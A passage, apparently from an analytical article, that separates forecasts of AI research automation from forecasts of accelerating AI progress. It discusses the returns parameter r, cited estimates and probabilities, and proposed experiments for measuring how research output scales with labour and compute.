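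According to Chan and colleagues, the share of research and development that Anthropic's AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic based this estimate partly on ratings by its own models. If the trend continues, the assumption that AI does all the research could soon be realistic. But a rising share of automated work is compatible with any value of *r*, since *r* describes how progress changes as research effort grows.

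Forecasts that AI research will be automated are therefore separate from forecasts that AI progress will accelerate. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and skilled forecasters gave 8%. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Jack Clark of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it.

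They point to the growing share of this work that AI does and to how quickly its abilities are improving. This supports an early date for automation, but it is weaker evidence of what would follow. AI could replace every researcher by 2028 and progress could still fizzle out if *r* were 0.7.

Companies could measure the missing quantities directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation and comparing their progress. A cheaper version would use AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more their teams could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.
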